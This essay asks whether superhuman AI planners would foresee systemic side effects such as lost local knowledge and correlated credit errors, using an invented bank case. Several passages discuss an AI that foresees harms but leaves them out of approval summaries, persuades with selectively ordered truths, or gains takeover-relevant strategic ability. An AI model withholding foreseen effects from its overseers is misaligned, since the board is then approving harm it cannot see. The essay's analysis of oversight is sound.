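# Whether superhuman planners would foresee systemic effects that human analysts miss

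## Effects that a plan's summary leaves out, and two ways they can be missed

In artificial intelligence (AI), planning means working out a sequence of actions that leads from the current situation to a goal. AI systems already draw up plans for software projects and other office work, and people approve or reject some of those plans before the work starts. If an AI system came to plan better than any person, someone would still have to decide whether to carry out its plans. That person would normally read a short summary instead of the full plan, which would be too long to read.

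Human analysts are fairly good at predicting the direct results of a decision, but poor at predicting those that arrive slowly or reach people through other people's behaviour. A superhuman planner might foresee these slower and less direct results, and the difficulty would then be getting it to report them. Or they might stay unpredictable, however capable the planner is.

### Why approval rests on a summary

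As AI agents (systems that act through software on their own) carry out longer chains of actions, humans cannot approve each one, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). It recommends placing human decisions at a few defined points, chosen by how risky and how reversible the action is. It is less clear how well a person can decide at such a point. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) lists several lines of work on supervising AI systems, but no literature on how human reviewers could keep up with large volumes of AI output.

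Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), an announcement about the company's AI programming tool, reports that users rejected 3% of requests to run a single action and 39% of whole plans. It also describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one plainly dangerous command among their routine permission prompts. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it, and the refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts. These figures suggest that people look harder at a plan than at its steps, though they deserve some caution because Anthropic published them to justify replacing the prompts with an automatic check. A rejection also shows only that users disliked something they were shown. Most testers let through a dangerous command that they could see, and people who read only a plan's summary have no chance to object to effects it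 omits.

An exchange in *The Friendly AI Game*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, shows why omission is hard to avoid. One participant proposed an AI that would submit every plan for approval to an emulation of its designer. An anonymous commenter imagined a plan of ten thousand tiny changes, each harmless, which together produce a catastrophe. The commenter argued that to present this plan to a human, the AI would have to reduce its predictions to the few that matter morally, and that an AI able to pick those out would not need the human. Another participant, ArisKatsaris, objected that a waitress can mention the peanuts in the ice cream without knowing whether the customer minds peanuts. Flagging an effect does take less knowledge than judging it, but a waitress has only one or two ingredients to mention. When ten thousand changes do their harm in combination, an AI that mentions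 everything to be safe gives the human the whole plan rather than a summary.

Harms of this sort are systemic effects, which are consequences that fall on many people, build up over time, or work through the reactions of institutions and markets. Many do all three, and the slow ones may become visible only years after the decision. Systemic effects are easy to leave out of a summary because each person's share in any one year looks too small to mention.

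### A lender's plan

Take an invented case. A national lender has 400 branches, and in each branch a loan officer decides which local firms and households get credit. The lender's AI planner proposes to replace the officers with a single credit model, a statistical program that scores every applicant in the country by one formula. The board reads a two-page summary and votes. Among the effects of the plan are these five:

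1. Lower lending costs. This is the purpose of the plan, and the lender can estimate it from its payroll and the number of applications.
2. Errors that strike all regions at once in a recession. Suppose that each officer typically misjudges the local default rate by two percentage points, and that the officers' mistakes are independent of one another. Over 400 branches of equal size the mistakes mostly cancel, and the national figure is off by about a tenth of a point (two divided by the square root of 400). A single model that is two points too optimistic in a recession is two points too optimistic everywhere.
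3. Slow loss of local knowledge. An officer knows which builder always pays late and always pays. After the officers leave, nobody gathers such facts, and no year's accounts show the loss.
4. Borrowers changing their conduct to suit the model. Once applicants learn what raises a score, some of them will work on the score and leave their finances as they were.
5. The failure of particular firms and towns. A firm that an officer would have carried through a bad year loses its credit, and a town loses its main employer.

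At first sight, the cost saving looks predictable to within a small margin. The shared error looks predictable in kind, and perhaps in size, but the date of the recession does not. A thoughtful analyst could predict which way local knowledge and borrowers' conduct would change, but would struggle to predict how fast or in what form. Predicting which firms and towns will fail looks close to hopeless, though it may be possible to estimate how many will.

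### Not foreseen, or foreseen and not reported

Suppose the board's summary covers the savings but not the plan's effect on local knowledge. Either the planner did not expect the effect, which is a foresight failure, or it expected the effect but left it out, which is a disclosure failure. Here, a planner "expects" an effect if its own forecasts give the effect a probability high enough to matter to the decision, whether or not the planner has an inner life. The board cannot tell which failure occurred by reading the summary, because either could produce the same two pages.

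The two failures need different remedies. To reduce foresight failures, the lender can buy better data, give the planner more computing time, try the model in a few branches, or introduce it in reversible stages. Making the planner more honest doesn't help, because it isn't withholding anything. *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target*, an essay on AI systems that do what their operators tell them, similarly says that asking such a system to predict the outcomes of a major request before acting on it is useful "in proportion to that AGI's capability for prediction" (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can do).

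When the planner expects an effect but the summary omits it, the lender can question the planner, inspect its internal computations, reward it for reporting bad news, or have a second system compare the summary with the forecasts behind it. Better forecasting doesn't fix this disclosure failure, because it only increases the number of expected effects that go unreported.

A plan's summary can fail its reader without stating anything false. *How to solve deception and still fail* describes how training an AI on human approval can favour plans that persuade people with true statements in a convenient order. The essay adds that people may fail to ask about an impact that they would recognise as important once they thought of it. A comment on the essay argues that "never mislead" is an impossible rule, because any statement moves some of the listener's expectations towards the truth and others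 away from it. If so, a good summary depends on knowing what its reader cares about. In personal notes on how one might build a planning system, Eli gives this job to a separate component, which explains the plan in simple terms and points out the consequences that a model of the user predicts the user would most dislike. Eli grants that this fails if the AI is working against the user. Even with a well-intentioned AI, it also fails for any consequence that the planner did not forecast.

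A planner may be able to predict the loss of local knowledge but never have run that forecast, because the goal it received concerned costs. This borderline case is a foresight failure by the definition, but one that is easy to fix, since a board member who asks what the officers know that is missing from the model may get a good answer. Neither set of remedies works for irreducible uncertainty, the part of the uncertainty about an outcome that no feasible gain in data, computation or skill removes. A summary can at most state that this uncertainty exists.

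### Scoring forecasts, and the forecast that a plan needs

Whether machines foresee more than people is partly a matter of measurement, and the usual measure is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the stated probabilities and what happened:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability the forecaster gave event $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25.

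Suppose that 100 firms borrow from the lender and 20 of them fail within five years. A baseline that assigns every firm the historical failure rate, say 20%, scores (20 × 0.64 + 80 × 0.04) / 100 = 0.16. The planner assigns a 60% chance of failure to 20 firms, of which 12 fail, and a 10% chance to the other 80, of which 8 fail. It scores (12 × 0.16 + 8 × 0.36 + 8 × 0.81 + 72 × 0.01) / 100 = 0.12.

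Both sets of forecasts are perfectly calibrated, meaning that events given a probability of, say, 70% happen about 70% of the time. Calibration alone is little evidence of skill, since the baseline has it and cannot tell one firm from another. The planner's skill shows in the drop from 0.16 to 0.12, so a score means little without a simple baseline's score on the same questions. Even with this skill, the planner would make many errors if it had to name the firms that will fail. Of the 20 firms it marks as probable failures, 8 survive, and 8 of the 20 actual failures come from the group it rated as safe.

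All of these are ordinary forecasts, which give the probability that something will happen. A conditional forecast gives the probability of an outcome given that some event or decision occurs, for example that a town's main employer fails given that the lender adopts the plan. The board wants to know what adopting the plan would cause, which a conditional forecast doesn't tell it. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* explains that a 90% probability of A given B tells you how likely A is if you observe B, but not how likely A would be if you made B happen. (Futarchy is a proposal to make policy by betting markets.) *Conditional prediction markets are evidential not causal* writes the missing quantity as P(A | do(B)) and gives a case where the two probabilities differ. A government might pass a law on clothing only after early signs that sales of a certain shoe are booming, so high sales are likely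 given the law even though the law contributes nothing to them.

A common cause creates the same problem. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* gives an example in which an election result and a nuclear attack both depend on whether Kim Jong-Un still leads North Korea. The market price then implies a one-in-three chance of attack if Hillary Clinton wins. That figure is of no use to a voter, because her victory would not help cause the attack.

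The lender's board could make this mistake. In a hypothetical set of 100 possible futures, 50 have a recession. Recessions put the board under pressure to cut costs, so it adopts the plan in 40 of those 50 futures but in only 10 of the others. The town's employer fails half the time in a recession and a tenth of the time otherwise, whatever the lender does. The employer then fails in 42% of the futures with the plan and 18% of those without it. A flawless conditional forecast would give those two numbers and make the plan look ruinous, even though the plan has no effect on the employer's 30% chance of failure. If the board instead adopted the plan mainly in good times, a harmful plan could look harmless.

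A forecast about a plan must therefore estimate how much the decision itself would change the probability of the outcome. Planners can do this by holding the common causes fixed, if they know them, or by running an experiment. For example, the lender could give the new model to only 40 randomly chosen branches. This would measure the saving well, but small, short trials tend not to produce systemic effects. The trial would measure the nationwide error badly, because 360 officers would still be making independent mistakes and a two-year trial would end before much local knowledge was lost.

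### Merton's list of causes

*The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action*, a 1936 paper by the sociologist Robert K. Merton, gives five reasons why deliberate action so often has results that nobody expected. The first is ignorance, which covers both knowledge that people could acquire but don't, because it takes time and effort, and outcomes that depend on so many interacting circumstances that nobody could predict them. The second is error, which includes the habit of assuming that what worked before will work again. The third is what Merton called the "imperious immediacy of interest", in which people want the near result so much that they do not look past it. The fourth is basic values, which can have the same effect. In an example Merton took from Max Weber, Protestants worked hard and spent little out of religious duty, and the wealth they accumulated weakened that sense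 of duty. The fifth is self-defeating predictions, which fail because people hear them and act differently.

A stronger planner would overcome only some of the causes on this list, and only part of the first, ignorance. More data and computation would remove the ignorance that exists because finding out takes too much time or money. They would also remove much of the error, since a planner need not judge a credit model on ten prosperous years just because those records are available. Immediate interest can be removed from the planner but may remain in the board, which has this year's savings to think about. A planner trained to win the board's approval may then learn to write for that interest and leave out effects it has foreseen. Values are harder to place, since someone who acts from duty may know the consequences and go ahead. Chance interactions and self-defeating predictions seem hard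 to overcome by any means, though people dispute how hard.

On one view, a planner with enough data and skill could find most of the systemic effects that human analysts miss, so the remaining problem is to make it report what it expects. On the other view, no planner could foresee most of these effects, because of the complexity of social systems and the way people react, so even a perfectly honest summary would leave them out.

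## The case that stronger planners would foresee more

People who expect a stronger planner to foresee most systemic effects argue that human analysts miss them because of limits a machine need not share. An analyst has a few weeks, knows two or three subjects well, and stops listing consequences once there are enough to present at a meeting.

### What an analyst has no time for

Telling the Future (2026), a newsletter by a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, reports that an AI system can do in half an hour research and analysis that would take the newsletter's author a week. For one tournament question, Preseen's system read Amharic election results in files from Ethiopia's election board. For another, it checked Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travels. The author still rates AI systems' judgement below that of people, but now thinks judgement matters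 less than it seems, because forecasters often rely on it when proper analysis would take too long. The author has a commercial tie to the field, and both questions came from a seasonal tournament, where questions are resolved quickly. The claim about speed is still easy to believe, and the lender's plan shows how much difference speed could make.

The loss of local knowledge is one example. The officers leave, nobody visits the builder who always pays late, the lender's records shrink to what applicants type into a form, and the next version of the credit model learns from those records alone. Each step is fairly obvious to someone who has thought of the one before it, but an analyst has many such chains to follow. If the plan has five direct consequences worth checking, each of these has five more, and so on for four steps, there are 780 consequences to check (5 + 25 + 125 + 625). At an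 hour each, they would take about twenty working weeks, so a sensible analyst would stop after the first two steps, which take thirty hours. At the speed that Telling the Future reports, a machine would finish all four steps in about ten hours.

Much of what a stronger planner found would be guesswork. If each step has a 70% chance of following from the one before, the end of a four-step chain has only a 24% chance of happening by that route. But several routes may lead to the same result, and a planner that has traced them all can notice this.

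Small harms are easier to deal with, because they mostly need adding up. Suppose that loan officers who know a customer can skip some of the paperwork, and that under the credit model each of the lender's two million customers spends an extra fifteen minutes a year on forms. An analyst would leave fifteen minutes out of a report to the board, but the total is 500,000 hours a year. The 400 officers it replaces work 1,700 hours each, or 680,000 in all, so nearly three-quarters of the time the lender saves would be shifted to its customers. A planner that can track ten thousand such effects would have no reason to leave this one out.

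An analyst may suspect that a single model could fail everywhere at once, but testing that suspicion by simulation also takes time. A planner could run the model on the records of past recessions, and then on thousands of invented ones. If the model's predicted default rate is two percentage points too low, $10 billion of loans would produce $200 million of unexpected defaults, compared with $10 million if loan officers made the decisions and their independent mistakes mostly cancelled. The runs might also show that the officers' mistakes are less independent than assumed, since officers read the same newspapers and can all be too optimistic in the same year. In that case the plan is less dangerous than the simple calculation suggests. These results depend on assumptions about how borrowers behave, which more computing time doesn't improve by itself.

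More reading also doesn't uncover facts that nobody wrote down, such as what an officer knows about the builder. Unlike an analyst, a planner could interview all 400 officers on the same afternoon, but people who are about to lose their jobs may not say much. Telling the Future also reports that AI forecasters sometimes miss connections that other forecasters would make. This weakens the argument, because a planner gains little from reading everything if it fails to connect what it has read. The author thinks developers can probably overcome this flaw, and notes that human forecasters have it too.

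### Not omniscient, but possibly far above people

Even with these handicaps, human analysts might already do about as well as anyone could. Researchers call the gap between the best human performance at a task and the best possible performance headroom. *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), a page from AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, illustrates it with three games. Tic-tac-toe has no headroom, because most people learn as children how to force a draw. Chess has plenty, and the best machine has beaten the best human since 1997. In pinball, no player, however intelligent, can plan the next move if the ball will bounce more than a few times before it comes back.

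Pinball is chaotic, which means that small uncertainties about its present state grow exponentially. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) use chaos to question the assumption that a superintelligence would far outperform people at almost everything. They argue that the best possible performance on some tasks is so limited that even unlimited intelligence would not help much.

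A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Superintelligence is not omniscience* objects that the post merges two claims. The commenter agrees that a superintelligence would not be omniscient, but thinks there is ample room for it to surpass humans. They imagine an AI that can imitate ten trillion unusually smart and conscientious people working together at a hundred times human speed, which would be far ahead of us even though it would not know everything.

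The Brier scores for the 100 borrowing firms show how both claims can be true. The historical failure rate scored 0.16 and the planner 0.12. Suppose that no forecaster could do better than 0.12, and that the lender's best analyst scores 0.15. The best possible score is then still far from the 0 that an omniscient forecaster would get, but the planner has made all of the possible improvement on the historical rate and the analyst only a quarter of it.

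Heninger and Johnson accept more of this case than their title suggests. They write that many tasks undoubtedly leave ample headroom, and find it a bit suspicious to assume that humans are close to the maximum possible intelligence. AI Impacts likewise grants that people are bad at many things that do not seem inherently unpredictable. The remaining dispute is whether forecasting a bank's effect on a town is more like chess or more like pinball. The reply on LessWrong does not settle this question, which nobody can settle by reasoning about intelligence in general.

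Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue that intelligence matters less for distant goals than for near ones, because planning for distant goals relies more on rules of thumb than on detailed prediction. They cite Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists have higher cognitive abilities than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. AI Impacts replies that finding good rules of thumb and knowing how to use them is itself difficult. In its view, the benefit of extra intelligence shrinks in chaotic settings but stays well above zero, and the Swedish pattern could also arise because chief executives need charisma. The data are also weak evidence about machines, since they compare people with other people.

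In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom names six abilities that would be particularly useful to an AI that wanted to take control of the world. One is strategizing, in which he includes forecasting. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, describes strategizing as the ability to achieve distant goals and overcome opposition. It also reports his view that an AI with a few narrow skills could use them to build others, so a planner that was poor at predicting how towns respond might not stay poor at it. But Bostrom measures these abilities relative to other agents, so a planner could outmanoeuvre every rival and still forecast social effects only a little better than they do, particularly if it reached its goals in ways that needed little forecasting.

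### Plans that need less prediction

Unlike a weather forecaster, a planner can choose to some extent what it has to predict, because it chooses its plan. Another commenter on *Superintelligence is not omniscience* argues that nobody with a trustworthy oracle (an AI that only answers questions) would ask it to predict unpredictable things. They would ask it for plans, and it would come up with plans that don't rely on such predictions.

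In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, Heninger (2023) calculates that nobody can predict the ball's path among the discs at the top of a pinball table for more than about twelve bounces. Yet some people are much better at pinball than others. Professionals keep the ball away from the parts of the table where its motion is chaotic. They catch it on a flipper and aim it at a ramp that scores well and returns it to the flippers. Heninger still sees a limit on how well people can play, because they have to work around what they cannot predict. In a long reply on LessWrong, a commenter argues that control usually involves working around unpredictability in this way, and that a limit on predicting the ball does not limit the score. Another commenter quotes Gwern as saying that professionals can play for days without losing a ball.

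The lender's planner could also look for a safer part of the table by proposing twenty separately built credit models, each covering twenty branches. If the models' mistakes are independent, they partly cancel, as the officers' do, and a typical error of two points in each model becomes an error of about 0.45 points nationally. The board would then be much less exposed to the next recession, even though nobody can predict when it will come. But models trained on the same records tend to make the same mistakes, so the planner would have to find different data for each.

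The long reply on pinball unintentionally illustrates one limit of choosing predictable plans. It suggests that a government could deal with hurricanes by adjusting tax and insurance policy decades in advance to stop subsidising holiday homes on the coast. The government could do this without forecasting any storm, but it would need to forecast how the policy affects house prices, town budgets and elections, which are the kind of systemic effects that analysts miss.

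A planner also has to work out which parts of a society are hard to predict, whereas a pinball player can see where the discs are. The most predictable plan may suit the planner better than the people it affects. For example, the lender could make its results much easier to foresee by lending only to large firms with long contracts, but the corner shops would then have to borrow elsewhere.

### Steering by small corrections

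When a plan cannot avoid chaos, frequent correction can make up for poor prediction. Ott, Grebogi and Yorke (1990), in *Controlling Chaos*, showed how small nudges can do this. A chaotic system never settles down, but its possible motions typically include infinitely many regular cycles. These cycles are unstable, in the way that a pencil balanced on its point is unstable, so the system passes near one and then drifts off. The method picks a useful cycle and holds the system to it:

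1. Record the system's behaviour and find some of the cycles in the record. Nobody needs to know the system's equations.
2. Choose a cycle. Measure how fast the system drifts away from it, and how far the cycle moves when someone slightly changes an adjustable setting.
3. Wait until the system happens to come close to the cycle.
4. On each pass, measure the deviation and change the setting just enough for the system's own motion to bring it back.

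A one-dimensional version shows why this needs so little precision. Let $x_n$ be the deviation from the cycle on pass $n$, and let $\lambda$ (greater than 1) be the factor by which a deviation grows from one pass to the next. Let $p_n$ be the nudge, in units that make a nudge of 1 move the cycle by 1. The next deviation, and the nudge that reduces it to zero, are

$$x_{n+1} = p_n + \lambda\,(x_n - p_n), \qquad p_n = \frac{\lambda}{\lambda - 1}\,x_n$$

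If deviations double on each pass, the right nudge is twice the deviation. A measurement error of 0.001 then makes the nudge wrong by 0.002 and leaves the system 0.002 off course on the next pass. Because the controller measures and corrects again on every pass, the deviation stays at about 0.002. If the corrections stop, it doubles each time and exceeds 1 after nine more passes. A controller can therefore steer for a thousand passes with an instrument accurate to 0.001, but a forecast a thousand passes ahead would need a starting measurement accurate to about 300 decimal places.

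Ott and colleagues tested their two-dimensional version on a standard set of chaotic equations, using 128 random starting points. Control took longer to begin when they allowed only smaller nudges, and their formula implies that halving the largest permitted nudge more than doubles the average wait. When they added random noise, the system stayed near the chosen state but occasionally burst away from it, less often when the noise was weaker. *The control of chaos* reviews later research, including ways of guiding a system towards the desired region.

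The long reply to *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* concludes from such cases that speed of control, quality of prediction and strength of intervention can substitute for one another. For example, the hot gas in a fusion reactor is extremely chaotic and would disperse within milliseconds, but fast, fairly simple controllers hold it in place.

Firms and governments also correct their course, though usually at a cost. In *Prediction*, Millner and Heyen (2018) built an economic model to find out how much long-range foresight firms and governments need. A decision-maker in the model tries to match a moving target, such as the best quantity to produce at next month's prices. Each period, she loses more the further she is from the target, and changing her choice costs her an amount proportional to the square of the change. One change of ten units therefore costs ten times as much as ten changes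 of one unit, so she benefits from seeing changes coming and adjusting gradually. Every period she receives new forecasts for all future dates. Even when adjustment is expensive and the distant future is very uncertain, accurate short-range forecasts can be worth much more to her than accurate long-range ones.

The result does not extend to decisions that people make only once. The American Economic Association's summary of the work, *Flexible decision-making and short-term forecasts* (2021), gives the example of farmers, who choose a crop at the start of the season and cannot change it two months later. The lender's plan includes both kinds of decision. The lender can change the score that a borrower needs every week, but it cannot easily get back an officer who has taken a job elsewhere, so that part of the plan depends on the long-range forecast.

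### Where steering fails

One commenter on *Superintelligence is not omniscience* points out that a chaotic system stays under control only while the controller remains connected to it. AI Impacts notes that people can partly control the weather, for example by seeding clouds, but would have to adjust their inputs daily.

The controller must also keep up with the system. Alsing, Gavrielides and Kovanis studied systems that change as fast as an experimenter can measure and respond in *History-dependent control of unstable periodic orbits* (1994). They calculated each nudge one or more cycles in advance, which brings back some of the need for prediction. Social change is seldom that fast, but measurements of it can be very slow. If a town's decline appears in the statistics five years after the lender's decision, the lender is correcting for the town as it was five years ago.

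Other people also try to influence the system a planner is acting on. The same LessWrong discussion includes the argument that controllers with tighter feedback loops can cancel an intervention with much less intelligence than it took to design. They can become still harder to influence by basing some decisions on randomness that nobody else can predict or tamper with. The lender's rivals, for example, might include a small local bank whose manager hears on Monday that a good firm has lost its credit and lends to it on Tuesday. A credit model updated quarterly will always react later than she does. Her loan makes the plan less harmful to that firm, but she also takes the better of the rejected borrowers, and the planner now has to predict her as well.

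The most serious difficulty is that, by steering, a planner can control only the outcomes it measures. Suppose the lender tells its planner to keep defaults at 2% of loans. Of every 1,000 applicants, 70 would default if they got a loan. In the first year the model refuses 100 applicants, 52 of whom would have defaulted, so 18 of the 900 accepted applicants default and the rate is 2%. Ten years later, the model is worse at telling good applicants from bad because the officers' knowledge is gone. The planner corrects for this by refusing 300 applicants, 56 of whom would have defaulted. Of the 700 accepted applicants, 14 default, so the rate is still 2%. But the number of sound applicants refused a loan has risen from 48 to 244 in every thousand, and the default rate doesn't show this because it counts only people who got loans.

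A planner of this kind might not even forecast the damage. The long reply to *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* describes an AI that learns from rewards and has two possible actions. One leads into a completely chaotic environment, and the other earns the maximum reward. The AI learns to take the second action every time, so it never learns anything about the chaos. The example is good evidence for the commenter's claim that chaos need not limit an agent's success. But it also weakens the hope that successful planners will know about side effects, because an agent doesn't need to model what its goal doesn't depend on, and it needs to foresee less as it gets better at steering.

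Those who expect stronger planners to foresee more can answer that people should include side effects in the goal or ask the planner about them. A firm's closure is on the public record whether or not the lender refused it a loan, and a planner that can trace 780 consequences in an afternoon and an evening can trace those of a refusal. If skill can predict these effects, the planner will then have a forecast of them. On this view, the remaining problem is getting the planner to tell the board what it expects.

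## The case that social systems stay unpredictable for any planner

Other writers doubt that even a highly skilled planner could predict most of these effects. Some argue that so many people and firms act on one another that any planner's forecast is of little use after a few years. Others point out that people make discoveries, change their minds and read forecasts about themselves. The second group of arguments is decades older than the debate about AI and does not depend on chaos.

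### Why foresight might pay less at longer range

Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, use "3-dimensional chess" to mean long-range strategies too elaborate for people to follow. They accept that future AI systems could process information far better than people, but they expect this to help most with work that people can judge on its own merits, such as software or the design of a bridge. A company's or country's strategy takes years to show results, and those results depend on large numbers of people whose behavior is hard to predict.

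Barak and Edelman illustrate the argument with a simplified graph. The further ahead an event is, the more uncertain it becomes, and the more skill, data and computation the best possible forecast takes. Many real systems become unpredictable beyond some horizon, where even a sophisticated forecaster can do no better than a simple heuristic such as the historical average, which takes only modest skill to use. They give weather forecasting as an example and think macroeconomic forecasting behaves in much the same way. They do not claim that societies meet the formal definition of chaos.

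A small calculation shows how the advantage could fade even without chaos. Suppose that a town's unemployment rate tends to return to its average. Each year, 70% of the previous year's gap from the average remains, and new shocks are added. One forecaster always guesses the average. Another knows today's rate exactly and also knows the 70% rule. The second forecaster's mean squared error is lower by a fraction that depends on how many years ahead, $h$, they are forecasting:

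$$\text{reduction in squared error} = 0.7^{2h}$$

This comes to 49% for next year, 24% for two years ahead, less than 3% for five years and less than 0.1% for ten.

The calculation assumes that nobody can foresee the shocks. An analyst may count a factory closure as a shock, but a planner that had read the factory's order book might have expected it. The two sides disagree about how many shocks a better planner could foresee.

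Besides a forecast of the unemployment rate, the lender's board needs an estimate of how much its plan would change that rate. Suppose the plan raises average unemployment in the town from 6% to 7%. The extra point would remain in year ten, even though nobody can tell whether the actual rate will then be 5% or 9%. A planner that understood the cause could forecast the extra point, but someone who relied on the historical average would miss it, because that average predates the plan. So the fading advantage in Barak and Edelman's graph does not by itself show that a plan's long-run effects are unpredictable.

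Their essay also bears on which plans people can approve from a summary. They imagine an "AI advisor" that might recommend selling a product at a loss and explain that this would gain market share, a measure people understand. They contrast it with an "AI CEO" whose strategy has no short explanation. Similarly, a chess program may sacrifice its queen because it has a good answer to every possible reply, and the only full justification is an enormous tree of moves. A company would have to follow such a strategy blindly. Barak and Edelman see little to no evidence that strategies like this would be useful in the real world, where too many things happen that the tree doesn't include.

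If they are right, boards lose little by refusing plans too intricate to summarise. But a plan that is easy to explain, such as replacing 400 loan officers with a credit model, can still have systemic effects that nobody foresees.

A commenter on the essay objects that an AI needs to find only one such strategy that works, so Barak and Edelman would have to rule out all of them. The objection is fair if the worry is an AI takeover. It matters less to a board that wants a list of side effects, because the board needs a planner that forecasts well in general, and a single success would not give it that.

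### Test scores of Swedish leaders

The Swedish scores that Barak and Edelman cite as evidence come from cognitive tests that the army gave to young men. The scale runs from 1 to 9, with an average of about 5.

| Occupation | Cognitive score | Yearly earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|
| Mayors | 6.2 | 679 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 802 |
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 675 |
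| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 1,046 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 1,926 |
| Doctors | 7.4 | 640 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 568 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 530 |
| Political scientists | 6.8 | 513 |

Barak and Edelman treat politicians and chief executives as the people who plan furthest ahead. If fast processing of information were the key to leading a company, they argue, chief executives would come from the top 0.1% of scorers on cognitive tests. But even those who run the largest firms score less than one standard deviation above the average, a level that roughly a fifth of all men reach. Given how much companies pay their chief executives, Barak and Edelman doubt that they are overlooking cleverer candidates.

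The table fits Barak and Edelman's view less well than it first appears to. Chief executives of larger firms have higher scores, and those of the largest firms come within a tenth of a point of lawyers and judges. Larger firms presumably plan further ahead and involve more people, so on that view intelligence should matter less there. Another comment under the essay disputes how Barak and Edelman sort the occupations. Mathematicians may follow a programme for decades, as when Grigori Perelman completed a proof that Richard Hamilton had outlined, while many companies care mostly about the next quarter and many politicians about the next election.

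AI Impacts suggested that chief executives also need charisma, and that explanation fits the numbers too. If intelligence and charisma were unrelated, only one person in a million would be in the top 0.1% for both, or about ten people in a country the size of Sweden, so a firm that wants both has to settle for less of each. Army psychologists also rated many of the same recruits for leadership, and economists and political scientists scored among the lowest of these occupations.

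The unemployment example also supports AI Impacts' reply that extra intelligence helps less at long range, but that forecasting doesn't necessarily require less skill. Cutting the error by 3% at five years takes exactly the same knowledge of the town as cutting it by 49% at one year. AI Impacts also says that a "time horizon" should account for how complex or chaotic the system is. Astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead, but nobody can predict a pinball's path twenty bounces ahead.

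### How close people may already be to the limit

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the testable prediction that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the people work in teams and have simple automated tools. They argue that machines beat people at chess because people are slow, but that speed is irrelevant in most other areas. In many of those areas, including forecasting, they expect chance in the events themselves to cause a high "irreducible error", and they think people already perform close to that limit.

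They are unsure how much allowance to make for minor human faults such as poor calibration, and this could decide whether the prediction succeeds. In the earlier example of 100 borrowing firms, the historical failure rate scored 0.16 and the planner 0.12. A human forecaster who sorted the firms exactly as the planner did, but gave the riskier group an 80% chance of failure instead of 60%, would score 0.128. Overconfidence alone would remove a fifth of the planner's improvement on the historical rate. A machine that corrected only this fault would score better than the human without knowing anything new about the firms, and people could disagree about whether it had meaningfully outperformed the human.

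Even if the prediction is right about elections, a planner might still foresee systemic effects. An election has a date and a handful of possible winners, and forecasters have had a lot of practice. Hardly anyone has practised forecasting how fast a bank loses its local knowledge, so people may be close to the limit of what can be predicted about elections but far from it on questions like this. However, Narayanan and Kapoor give a separate reason why a machine might not do much better than people here either. To learn more about how societies work, it would probably have to experiment on people and organisations, and the harm to society limits how many experiments anyone can run.

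Some people who expect far more from AI also accept that there are limits. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei imagines millions of copies of an AI system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields. As chief executive of Anthropic, he has a commercial interest in high expectations. Even so, he writes that a very powerful AI could predict a chaotic system only marginally further ahead than today's people and computers can. He suspects that the economy is a bit like such a system and needs mostly decentralised management, so he is somewhat sceptical that AI could solve the socialist calculation problem, which is how to run an economy from the centre as well as markets do.

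Amodei also finds it implausible that superhuman intelligence would add very little. Several East Asian economies grew by about 10% a year in the late twentieth century, and he credits planners who used a few policies, such as promoting exports. He thinks AI finance ministers might match or exceed this. But an export policy can succeed even if no one forecasts which villages will empty as workers move to the ports. Amodei's position is therefore much easier to reconcile with a planner that chooses good policies than with one that foresees all their effects.

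### Patterns without particulars

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in "The Theory of Complex Phenomena" (1964) that sciences of complex things, such as species, minds and societies, can often predict what kind of pattern will appear but not the particular events that make it up. For example, nobody can work out from the theory of evolution which species will appear next. The theory still rules many things out, and biologists would have to give it up if horses began to produce foals with wings.

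In his 1974 Nobel lecture, "The Pretence of Knowledge", Hayek illustrated the limits of prediction with a ball game between players of similar skill. If somebody knew the state of each player's attention, heart, lungs and muscles at every moment, they could probably predict the result. Nobody can learn all of this, so science cannot predict the result.

For the lender's plan, Hayek's distinction means that a planner could predict that some borrowers will work on their scores instead of their finances, and that rival lenders will pick up some of the sound firms the model refuses, but not which borrowers or firms. A summary containing only patterns might be enough for the board, which has to decide about the plan as a whole, but it would be much less useful to the owner of a firm in one of the towns.

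Hayek's ball game is an argument about missing data, and a superhuman planner would have far more data than any economist of his time. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson similarly argued to Amodei that companies such as Walmart and Uber are starting to hold enough central knowledge to understand consumers better than any decentralised process could, and that Hayek's view of who has the best local knowledge may therefore need revision.

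This is a serious objection, but it is strongest where the company itself handles the behaviour it wants to understand. Uber knows about journeys because people book them through Uber. A credit model likewise has data on payments, but not on the builder's reputation among his neighbours. Some of the missing knowledge also doesn't exist until somebody has to act. If the planner asked a loan officer in a good year whether she would carry the builder through a bad one, she might not know, because she would decide only after seeing how he talked about his debts. More data would therefore let a planner predict some of what Hayek thought unpredictable, but perhaps not all of it.

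### Discoveries that nobody has made yet

In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), the philosopher Karl Popper argued that nobody can predict the future course of history, because the growth of knowledge strongly influences it and nobody can predict by scientific methods how scientific knowledge will grow. He defended the second premise on logical grounds. A forecaster that could work out today what it will discover next year would have made the discovery today. More data would not weaken this argument, and Popper explicitly applied it to calculating machines and to societies of forecasters who influence one another.

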